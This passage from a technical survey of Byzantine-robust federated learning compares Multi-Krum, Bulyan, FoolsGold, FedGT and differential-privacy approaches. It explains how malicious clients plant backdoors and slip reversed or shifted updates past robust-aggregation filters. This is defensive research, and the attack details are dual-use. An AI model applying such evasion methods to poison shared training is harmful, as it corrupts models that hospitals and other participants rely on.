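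A limit on update size works less well against backdoors that target rare inputs. One attacker per round trained the model to read European-style 7s as 1s, and the backdoor worked half the time after 75 rounds despite the limit. On CIFAR-10, it took 500 rounds to make the model label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. Few honest clients have such images, so few updates counteract the backdoor, and the attacker doesn't need an oversized update. Clients that followed the protocol but trained on mislabelled data could plant these backdoors too.

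Lycklama and colleagues consider this acceptable for phones, because an attacker would need to control more than 1% of all devices to be selected so regularly. That reasoning doesn't apply to a group of hospitals, where a compromised member takes part in every round.

### Why a proof can't replace a comparison

A client can prove only statements about its own update and public information, so, unlike Multi-Krum, the check cannot compare that update with the ones other clients sent.

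In the example with updates of 0.9, 1, 1, 1.1 and −10, the median length is 1 and the limit is 1.5, so −10 fails. The attacker can send −1.5 instead, which lowers the average from 1 to 0.5. Multi-Krum would drop −1.5 because it is far from the other four. The length check accepts it, which would be correct if everyone else had sent about −1.5.

The attacker gains more when updates are noisy. Suppose the true gradient has length 0.1 and each honest update has length 1, because most of it is random noise. Seven attackers among 100 clients each send a vector of length 1.5 pointing opposite the true gradient. Along the true gradient, their updates sum to −10.5 and the 93 honest updates sum to +9.3, so the model moves backwards. Multi-Krum with f = 7 does only somewhat better, because it accepts identical backward vectors of length up to about 0.97, which cut the step by about 80% without reversing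 it.

Other checks can catch updates that point the wrong way if the server publishes a reference to compare them with. EIFFeL can check that an update is close to one computed from public data, or compare its direction with the last round's change to the model. In *ByzSFL* (2025), each client computes the weight that FLTrust would give its update and proves that the computation is correct. All of these depend on a good reference, and one computed from public data favours clients whose data resemble that public data.

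*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) compares each update's direction with the sum of all the updates in the same round. The server reads every update and proves to clients that it filtered them honestly. The design avoids Krum and the median because both need sorting and other steps that take a lot of computation to prove. If the updates were masked, clients could prove the same condition themselves after the server had published the sum. But the server would then learn both the sum of all the updates and the sum of the accepted ones, and if only one client failed the test, the difference would be that client's raw update.

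### Adding up in small groups

If clients run secure aggregation in small random groups, the server sees one sum per group and can compare the group averages itself with a rule such as Multi-Krum. The calculation is the same as in bucketing, the fix for uneven data described earlier, but here masks hide the individual updates.

One attacker spoils its whole group. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious, a random group of s clients contains no attacker with probability

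$$\frac{90}{100}\cdot\frac{89}{99}\cdots\frac{91-s}{101-s}.$$

| Clients per group | Groups | Chance that a group is clean | Clean groups on average | Other clients hiding each update | Multi-Krum's error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90% | 90 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 50 | 81% | 40.5 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 25 | 65% | 16.3 | 3 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 20 | 58% | 11.7 | 4 | None |
| 10 | 10 | 33% | 3.3 | 9 | None |

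The last column gives the largest possible squared error, as a multiple of the variance of a single honest update. It applies the bound by Bareilles and colleagues to the group averages, with each attacker in a different group. The bound is slightly lower for groups of two than without grouping, because averaging halves the variance of the honest inputs. With groups of five, ten attackers can corrupt half the groups, and the bound no longer gives any guarantee.

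Random grouping won't always produce that worst case, because some attackers may land in the same group. With groups of five, Krum tolerates eight bad inputs out of 20, but more than eight groups contain an attacker in about 45% of rounds. With groups of ten, two thirds of the groups contain an attacker on average, and a rule that follows the majority may favor the attackers.

An attacker can also hide a larger change inside a group. Averaging a group of four updates divides the attacker's deviation by four but only halves the noise from honest updates, so the attacker can deviate twice as far without standing out.

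Small groups protect clients poorly. In a group of two, each member can work out the other's update. If the ten malicious clients pass what they know to the server, an honest client has a 10% chance of exposure in each round, and more than half of honest clients would be exposed within seven rounds. The text attack described earlier showed that even a sum from four clients can leak.

### Which of the four rules can use group sums?

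Multi-Krum can run on group averages when masking hides the individual updates within each group. However, f then counts groups with at least one malicious client, and the guarantee covers the distance from the average of the clean groups. The server can't tell which member of a rejected group was malicious. With 25 groups of four, at most 10 malicious clients and f = 10, Multi-Krum keeps 15 groups and discards 40 clients, at least 30 of them honest.

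Bulyan can also run on group averages, but it needs at least 4f + 3 = 43 groups to tolerate ten that contain poisoned updates, so 100 clients can form groups of at most two. Its second stage limits how far an attacker can move each coordinate of the group averages.

FoolsGold needs a history for each client, and random groups don't provide one. Fixed groups would have histories, but sybils in different groups would have their updates mixed with those of honest clients, and several sybils in one group would look like a single participant. Averaging also makes the updates of honest groups more alike, which FoolsGold treats as a sign of collusion.

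DRACO can't use group sums unless clients copy their data, because two groups produce identical sums only if they hold the same examples.

### Regrouping

If the server forms new groups every round, it could identify persistent attackers by how often each client's group is tainted. With groups of five, an attacker's group is tainted in every round, while an honest client's group is tainted in only 35% of rounds. Given an accurate test for tainted groups, the server could tell attackers from honest clients within about ten rounds, provided that the same clients return.

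Nath and Kasyap (2026), in *CQSA*, propose splitting participants into random groups of four or five, with each group adding up its members' updates through entangled quantum states. The server would run Krum, Multi-Krum or another rule on the group sums. Small groups suit the hardware because noise quickly destroys large entangled states. Nath and Kasyap simulated only how well the states survive noise, with no model training or attacks, so their work doesn't show how well the filtering would perform.

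They acknowledge that small groups leak more, and argue that reshuffling prevents the server from seeing the same subset repeatedly. But reshuffling can also help the server. If 100 clients' updates stayed the same, about six different groupings into fives would give the server enough sums to solve for every update. Real updates change between rounds, but only slowly with momentum.

### Group testing

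*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) puts clients into overlapping groups within a single round. Laboratories use the same technique to find a few infected people with a small number of pooled blood tests. Suppose clients 1, 2 and 4 form one group and clients 2, 3 and 5 form another. If both groups look poisoned, client 2 is the most likely attacker, because any other explanation requires at least two attackers.

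Sums over overlapping groups can expose individual updates, so the groups need careful design. Xhemrishi and colleagues put 15 clients into eight overlapping groups of four, using a pattern from error-correcting codes. No matter how the server adds or subtracts the eight sums, the result still mixes the updates of at least four clients.

That guarantee does not cover the final sum. In the five-client example, suppose the server removes client 2 and then learns the sum of the other four updates. It can add the two group sums and subtract the final sum to get twice client 2's update. An honest client removed by mistake would therefore also lose its privacy. Clients could prevent this by computing fresh updates before the final sum.

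The server tests the groups once, early in training. It measures each group's model on 100 validation examples, sorts the groups into clusters, and labels the best-performing cluster clean. One version of FedGT then removes every client whose probability of being malicious exceeds a threshold. The other estimates the number of attackers and removes that many of the clients most likely to be malicious.

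The table shows results with five malicious clients out of 15. These clients labelled horses as deer on CIFAR-10 and melanomas as moles on ISIC2019, a set of skin images. Accuracy on ISIC2019 is the average over the classes. RFA approximates the geometric median through three secure sums per round.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: attack success | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Skin images: attack success | Skin images: accuracy |
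|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 78.1% | 38.7% | 60.3% |
| RFA | 25.2% | 79.7% | 38.5% | 61.7% |
| FedGT, threshold | 5.3% | 76.5% | 17.7% | 54.9% |
| FedGT, estimated number | 18.6% | 79.5% | 22.7% | 61.4% |
| All attackers removed | 3.7% | 80.5% | 20.0% | 61.0% |

FedGT weakened the attacks far more than RFA did, but its threshold version also lowered accuracy by removing honest clients. On the skin images, where clients' data differed, FedGT sometimes flagged honest clients with very unusual data. Xhemrishi and colleagues see this as partly beneficial, because removing those clients improved some results. But it can also exclude a clinic because its patients are unusual, which is the same unfairness that Krum causes.

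The attackers in these tests only mislabelled their data and didn't tune their updates to pass the group test. The pattern of groups also limits how many attackers FedGT can handle. Xhemrishi and colleagues chose a pattern in which five randomly placed attackers taint all eight groups at most 20% of the time. When all eight are tainted, FedGT still treats the best-performing cluster as clean, although it contains attackers.

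## Can added noise make it safe to show the server individual updates?

Length proofs and group sums keep updates masked but give up much of what Multi-Krum can do. Alternatively, each client can add random noise to its update before sending it, and the server can run Multi-Krum, Bulyan or any other rule on the noisy copies. The noise is meant to protect the client's privacy even though the server can read each copy.

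### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is the standard measure of how much such noise protects. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \;\leq\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta.$$

Anyone who sees the output therefore learns little about whether the data included a particular record. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure, such as one in a million. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a hospital's data include a certain patient. Ignoring δ, the output can raise that figure to at most 52.5% if ε is 0.1, 73% if ε is 1, and 99.995% if ε is 10.

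The server can apply any aggregation rule to the output, because no later calculation on it can weaken the privacy guarantee. A stricter version, client-level privacy, hides a client's whole data set instead of one record.

In the local form of differential privacy, clients don't trust the server and add the noise themselves. Each client shortens every record's gradient to at most a length C, averages a batch of b gradients, and adds Gaussian noise to each coordinate with standard deviation

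$$s = \frac{2C}{b}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

Replacing one record in a batch of b moves the average by at most 2C/b. With C = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε just under 1, a batch of 1,060 records needs noise of 0.01 per coordinate, about five times the largest change one record can make to the average.

This covers a single round, and the privacy loss accumulates over rounds. The simplest accounting adds up the ε of every round, while tighter methods give a total that grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Clients that draw each batch at random from a much larger data set can add less noise, because each round uses only a small share of their records.

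### Why the noise overwhelms Krum

A record could affect the gradient in any direction, so the client has to add noise to every coordinate. For a model with a million weights, noise of 0.01 per coordinate has a length of 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10. With ten clients and f = 2, Krum's guarantee requires the true gradient to be more than six times as long as the typical error of an honest update, which here means longer than 60. The guarantee therefore does not apply, because the clients have already shortened their gradients to a length of at most 1.

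To meet the condition, the noise would have to be 60 times smaller, and each client would need a batch of about 64,000 records in every round. Even these figures don't account for the ordinary differences between honest updates.

The noise also helps attackers hide, because they don't have to add any. The spread of 10 is the same as in the one-coordinate attack on Krum, so an attacker can again shift its update by about 10, which here is ten times the length of the longest honest gradient, and look no more distant than an honest client.

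Noise hides the similarity between updates that FoolsGold uses to detect sybils. If two sybils add the prescribed noise to the same gradient of length 1, the expected similarity of their updates is only about 0.01. As the noise averages out over many rounds, the similarity of their histories rises to about 0.5 after 100 rounds and 0.9 after 900, if both keep pushing in the same direction. But the same averaging also helps the server learn what honest clients' noise was meant to hide, which is why ε grows with the number of rounds.

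DRACO's majority vote fails at once if honest workers draw their own noise, because two workers with the same examples then send different answers.

### How large do the batches have to be?

*Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) analyzes this conflict for seven rules. For Krum and Bulyan, the batch size must grow at least in proportion to √(nd). The exhaustive search for the most compact group tolerates noise best, but even it needs batches of more than 5,000 for ResNet-50, an image network with 25.6 million weights. That figure leaves out constants, and the paper's proof gives about 38,000 when a fifth of the clients are Byzantine and ε and δ are as above.

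They tested the exhaustive search on a phishing detector with only 69 weights, trained by 11 clients, five of them Byzantine. With batches of 10, the noise alone hampered training. With batches of 50, training withstood either the noise or the attack, but the two together noticeably weakened the protection. With batches of 500, training withstood both together.

Later in 2021, Guerraoui and colleagues proved that if clients add any noise, no rule can satisfy a Krum-type noise condition throughout training. They could therefore guarantee only that the model reaches a region where the gradient is small but not zero, as with Krum's theorem. Larger batches shrink this region when there are both attackers and noise, but batch size has little effect on where training ends up when there is only one of the two.

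Their tests on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, supported this. In the harder settings, clients needed batches of at least 1,000 images to match the accuracy that private training without attackers reached with about 50. The best rule varied by setting, and Bulyan did best with three Byzantine clients among 15, weaker privacy and the small-shift attack. The models often learned reasonably well even where the theoretical condition did not hold, though the attacks may not have been the worst possible.

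### The three-way trade-off

Krum's condition may be too strict a test, so the conflict could come from the theory and not from the problem itself. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, asked what any method could achieve when each of n clients holds m records and the server is curious. Up to constants and logarithms, they proved that the training error can't be guaranteed to fall below

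$$\frac{d}{n(\varepsilon m)^2} + \frac{f}{n(\varepsilon m)^2} + \frac{f G^2}{n},$$

where G measures how much the honest clients' gradients differ.

The first term is the error due to privacy alone. Every weight needs noise, and averaging over n clients reduces it. The last term is the error due to robustness alone, which comes from uneven data. The middle term arises only when clients want both privacy and robustness. In the construction behind it, a rule that is accurate for every possible honest group must also reveal one client's private average, with an error at most about (n − f)/(f + 1) times the rule's own. Privacy requires that error to stay above some minimum, so the rule's error must have a minimum too.

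The middle term doesn't contain d, so for large models it is much smaller than the first (500,000 times smaller with a million weights and f = 2). Most of the unavoidable error from noise in these models therefore comes from privacy itself, whether or not anyone attacks. Ten times as many records per client would make the first two terms a hundred times smaller. The proof covers only strong privacy, which means ε below about 0.02 for ten clients with 10,000 records each.

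The bound limits even the best rule, and common rules do worse. With the median of each coordinate or the geometric median, the known guarantee has an extra factor of d in the middle term, which makes that term f times as large as the first. To avoid this, Allouah and colleagues propose a rule called SMEA. It measures the spread of every group of n − f updates in the direction where that group is widest, then averages the group with the smallest such spread. Combined with momentum, SMEA matches the bound up to a logarithmic factor for strongly convex problems, which have a single, well-defined minimum.

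SMEA is feasible for ten hospitals with f = 2, where it has to examine 45 groups, but for 100 clients with f = 20 it is as impractical as the exhaustive search.

*Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) also splits the error into a privacy term, a robustness term and a mixed term. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) relates an attacker's chance of hiding to how much of the honest participants' noise lies along the direction of the attack.

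### Adding the noise after the filter

In central differential privacy, a trusted server could filter the updates before any noise is added, then add noise only to the result. This needs less noise even for a plain average. If ten clients each add noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per coordinate, the noise in their average has a standard deviation of about 0.003. If the server averages first, one record can change the result only a tenth as much, so a standard deviation of 0.001 gives the same ε.

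The two values of ε describe different guarantees, and the central one offers no protection from the server. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) points out that the reported ε for the same algorithm can change by orders of magnitude depending on which guarantee is meant.

Krum doesn't get the full benefit of central noise. Changing one record can make it choose a different client, so its output can jump by the whole distance between two updates instead of a tenth of it. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding central noise to a robust rule may not be enough for convergence. In its method, the server first mixes each client's message with the previous round's noisy result. If that result makes up 90% of the mixture, the differences between messages shrink to a tenth,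 and so do any jumps. Momentum carries the new information into later rounds.

They also prove a lower bound for client-level privacy with a trusted server. The squared length of the remaining gradient is at least of the order of

$$\frac{f}{n}\,G^2 + \left(1+\frac{f}{n}\right)\frac{d\,G^2\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2 (n-f)^2}.$$

The number of records per client doesn't appear, because in the worst case all of a client's records are copies of one another. The number of clients matters a lot. With a million weights and ε = 1, leaving out constants and the logarithm, the second term is about 0.01 G² for 10,000 phones with 100 attackers. For ten hospitals with two attackers, it is about 19,000 G². That figure is far too large to take literally, but it is a clear sign that hiding a whole hospital among ten leaves little room for useful training.

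Clients who don't trust the server can get a similar result from secure computation. In one version of *DP-BREM* (2023), the clients jointly generate the noise and add it inside secure aggregation, with the same privacy and robustness guarantees as with a trusted server. DP-BREM uses centred clipping, which limits how far each client can pull the result and so suits central noise better than Krum. Giskard, the committee protocol described earlier, also adds noise inside the secure computation.

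Noise can also be added under plain secure aggregation. In the protocol by Del Pozzo and colleagues, each client adds a small share of noise, and the shares add up to enough to protect the total. But each update alone has too little noise to be safe without its mask, so this doesn't let the server run Multi-Krum. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) says that standard secure aggregation is also hard to use with algorithms whose noise must be correlated across rounds.

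### Noise that cancels between clients

Clients can also share noise in pairs, as they share masks, and the server can still filter their updates. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) presents one version, CafCor. One client in each pair adds a random Gaussian vector and the other subtracts it. Each client also adds a smaller amount of its own noise, which remains in the sum.

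This example reuses the three updates from the masking example, 9, 11 and −5, and leaves out each client's own noise. A and B share the value 4, A and C share −6, and B and C share 3.

| Client | Update | Shared noise | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | +4, −6 | 7 |
| B | 11 | −4, +3 | 10 |
| C | −5 | +6, −3 | −2 |

The three messages add up to 15, the true sum. If the server filters out C, the other two messages add up to 17 instead of 20, because the noise they share with C no longer cancels. Every client the filter removes makes the result noisier. The proved accuracy is close to that of a trusted server only when there are few malicious clients.

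CafCor's filter finds the direction in which the updates vary most, gives less weight to the updates furthest out in that direction, and repeats. The server needs only an upper limit on the number of attackers. If C gives the server its shared random seeds, the server can subtract the noise that C shares with A and B from their messages, but not the noise that A and B share with each other. The protection therefore weakens as more clients collude. It also depends on the server following the protocol.

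### Which privacy levels and accuracies have the tests reached?

The table shows accuracy under attack. The privacy guarantee ε covers a single record in the first three rows and a client's whole data set in the Giskard row.

| Test | Who adds the noise | Byzantine clients | ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guerraoui and colleagues, clothing images, 79,510 weights | Each client | 6 of 15 | 0.05 per round | Well below 60% |
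| Allouah and colleagues, phishing, 69 weights | Each client | 3 of 7 | 0.19 in total | About 75% |
| The same | Each client | 3 of 7 | 1.14 in total | About 80% |
| Touat and colleagues, handwritten characters, Giskard | The protocol, inside the median search | 24% of 11,850 | 100 in total | 63.1% |
| The same, median of noisy updates | Each client | 24% of 11,850 | 100 in total | 10% |

The clothing-image model reached 84–85% accuracy without noise or attackers. Its result with both is for the small-shift attack, and even batches of 1,500 didn't restore its accuracy. The phishing tests combined strong privacy with useful accuracy, though accuracy was slightly lower under the reversed-gradient attack. However, the phishing model has only 69 weights, so it avoids most of the problem, which grows with the number of weights, d.

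The last two rows show the reversed-gradient attack. CafCor's filter, applied to updates with ordinary independent noise, reached 16.0%. Against sign-flipping, Giskard stayed near 91% at every privacy level tested. It beat client noise by about 56 points at ε = 10 and 3 points at ε = 100. Touat and colleagues simulated where the noise was added but did not run the encrypted protocol.

The placement of the noise matters, but these privacy levels are weak. At ε = 100, an attacker could, under the formula, become practically certain that a client took part, although the actual leak may be smaller. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) comes closer to banking and healthcare. It combines clipping, client noise and a trimmed average of each coordinate, but it relies on a simulation and tests only sign-flipping attacks.
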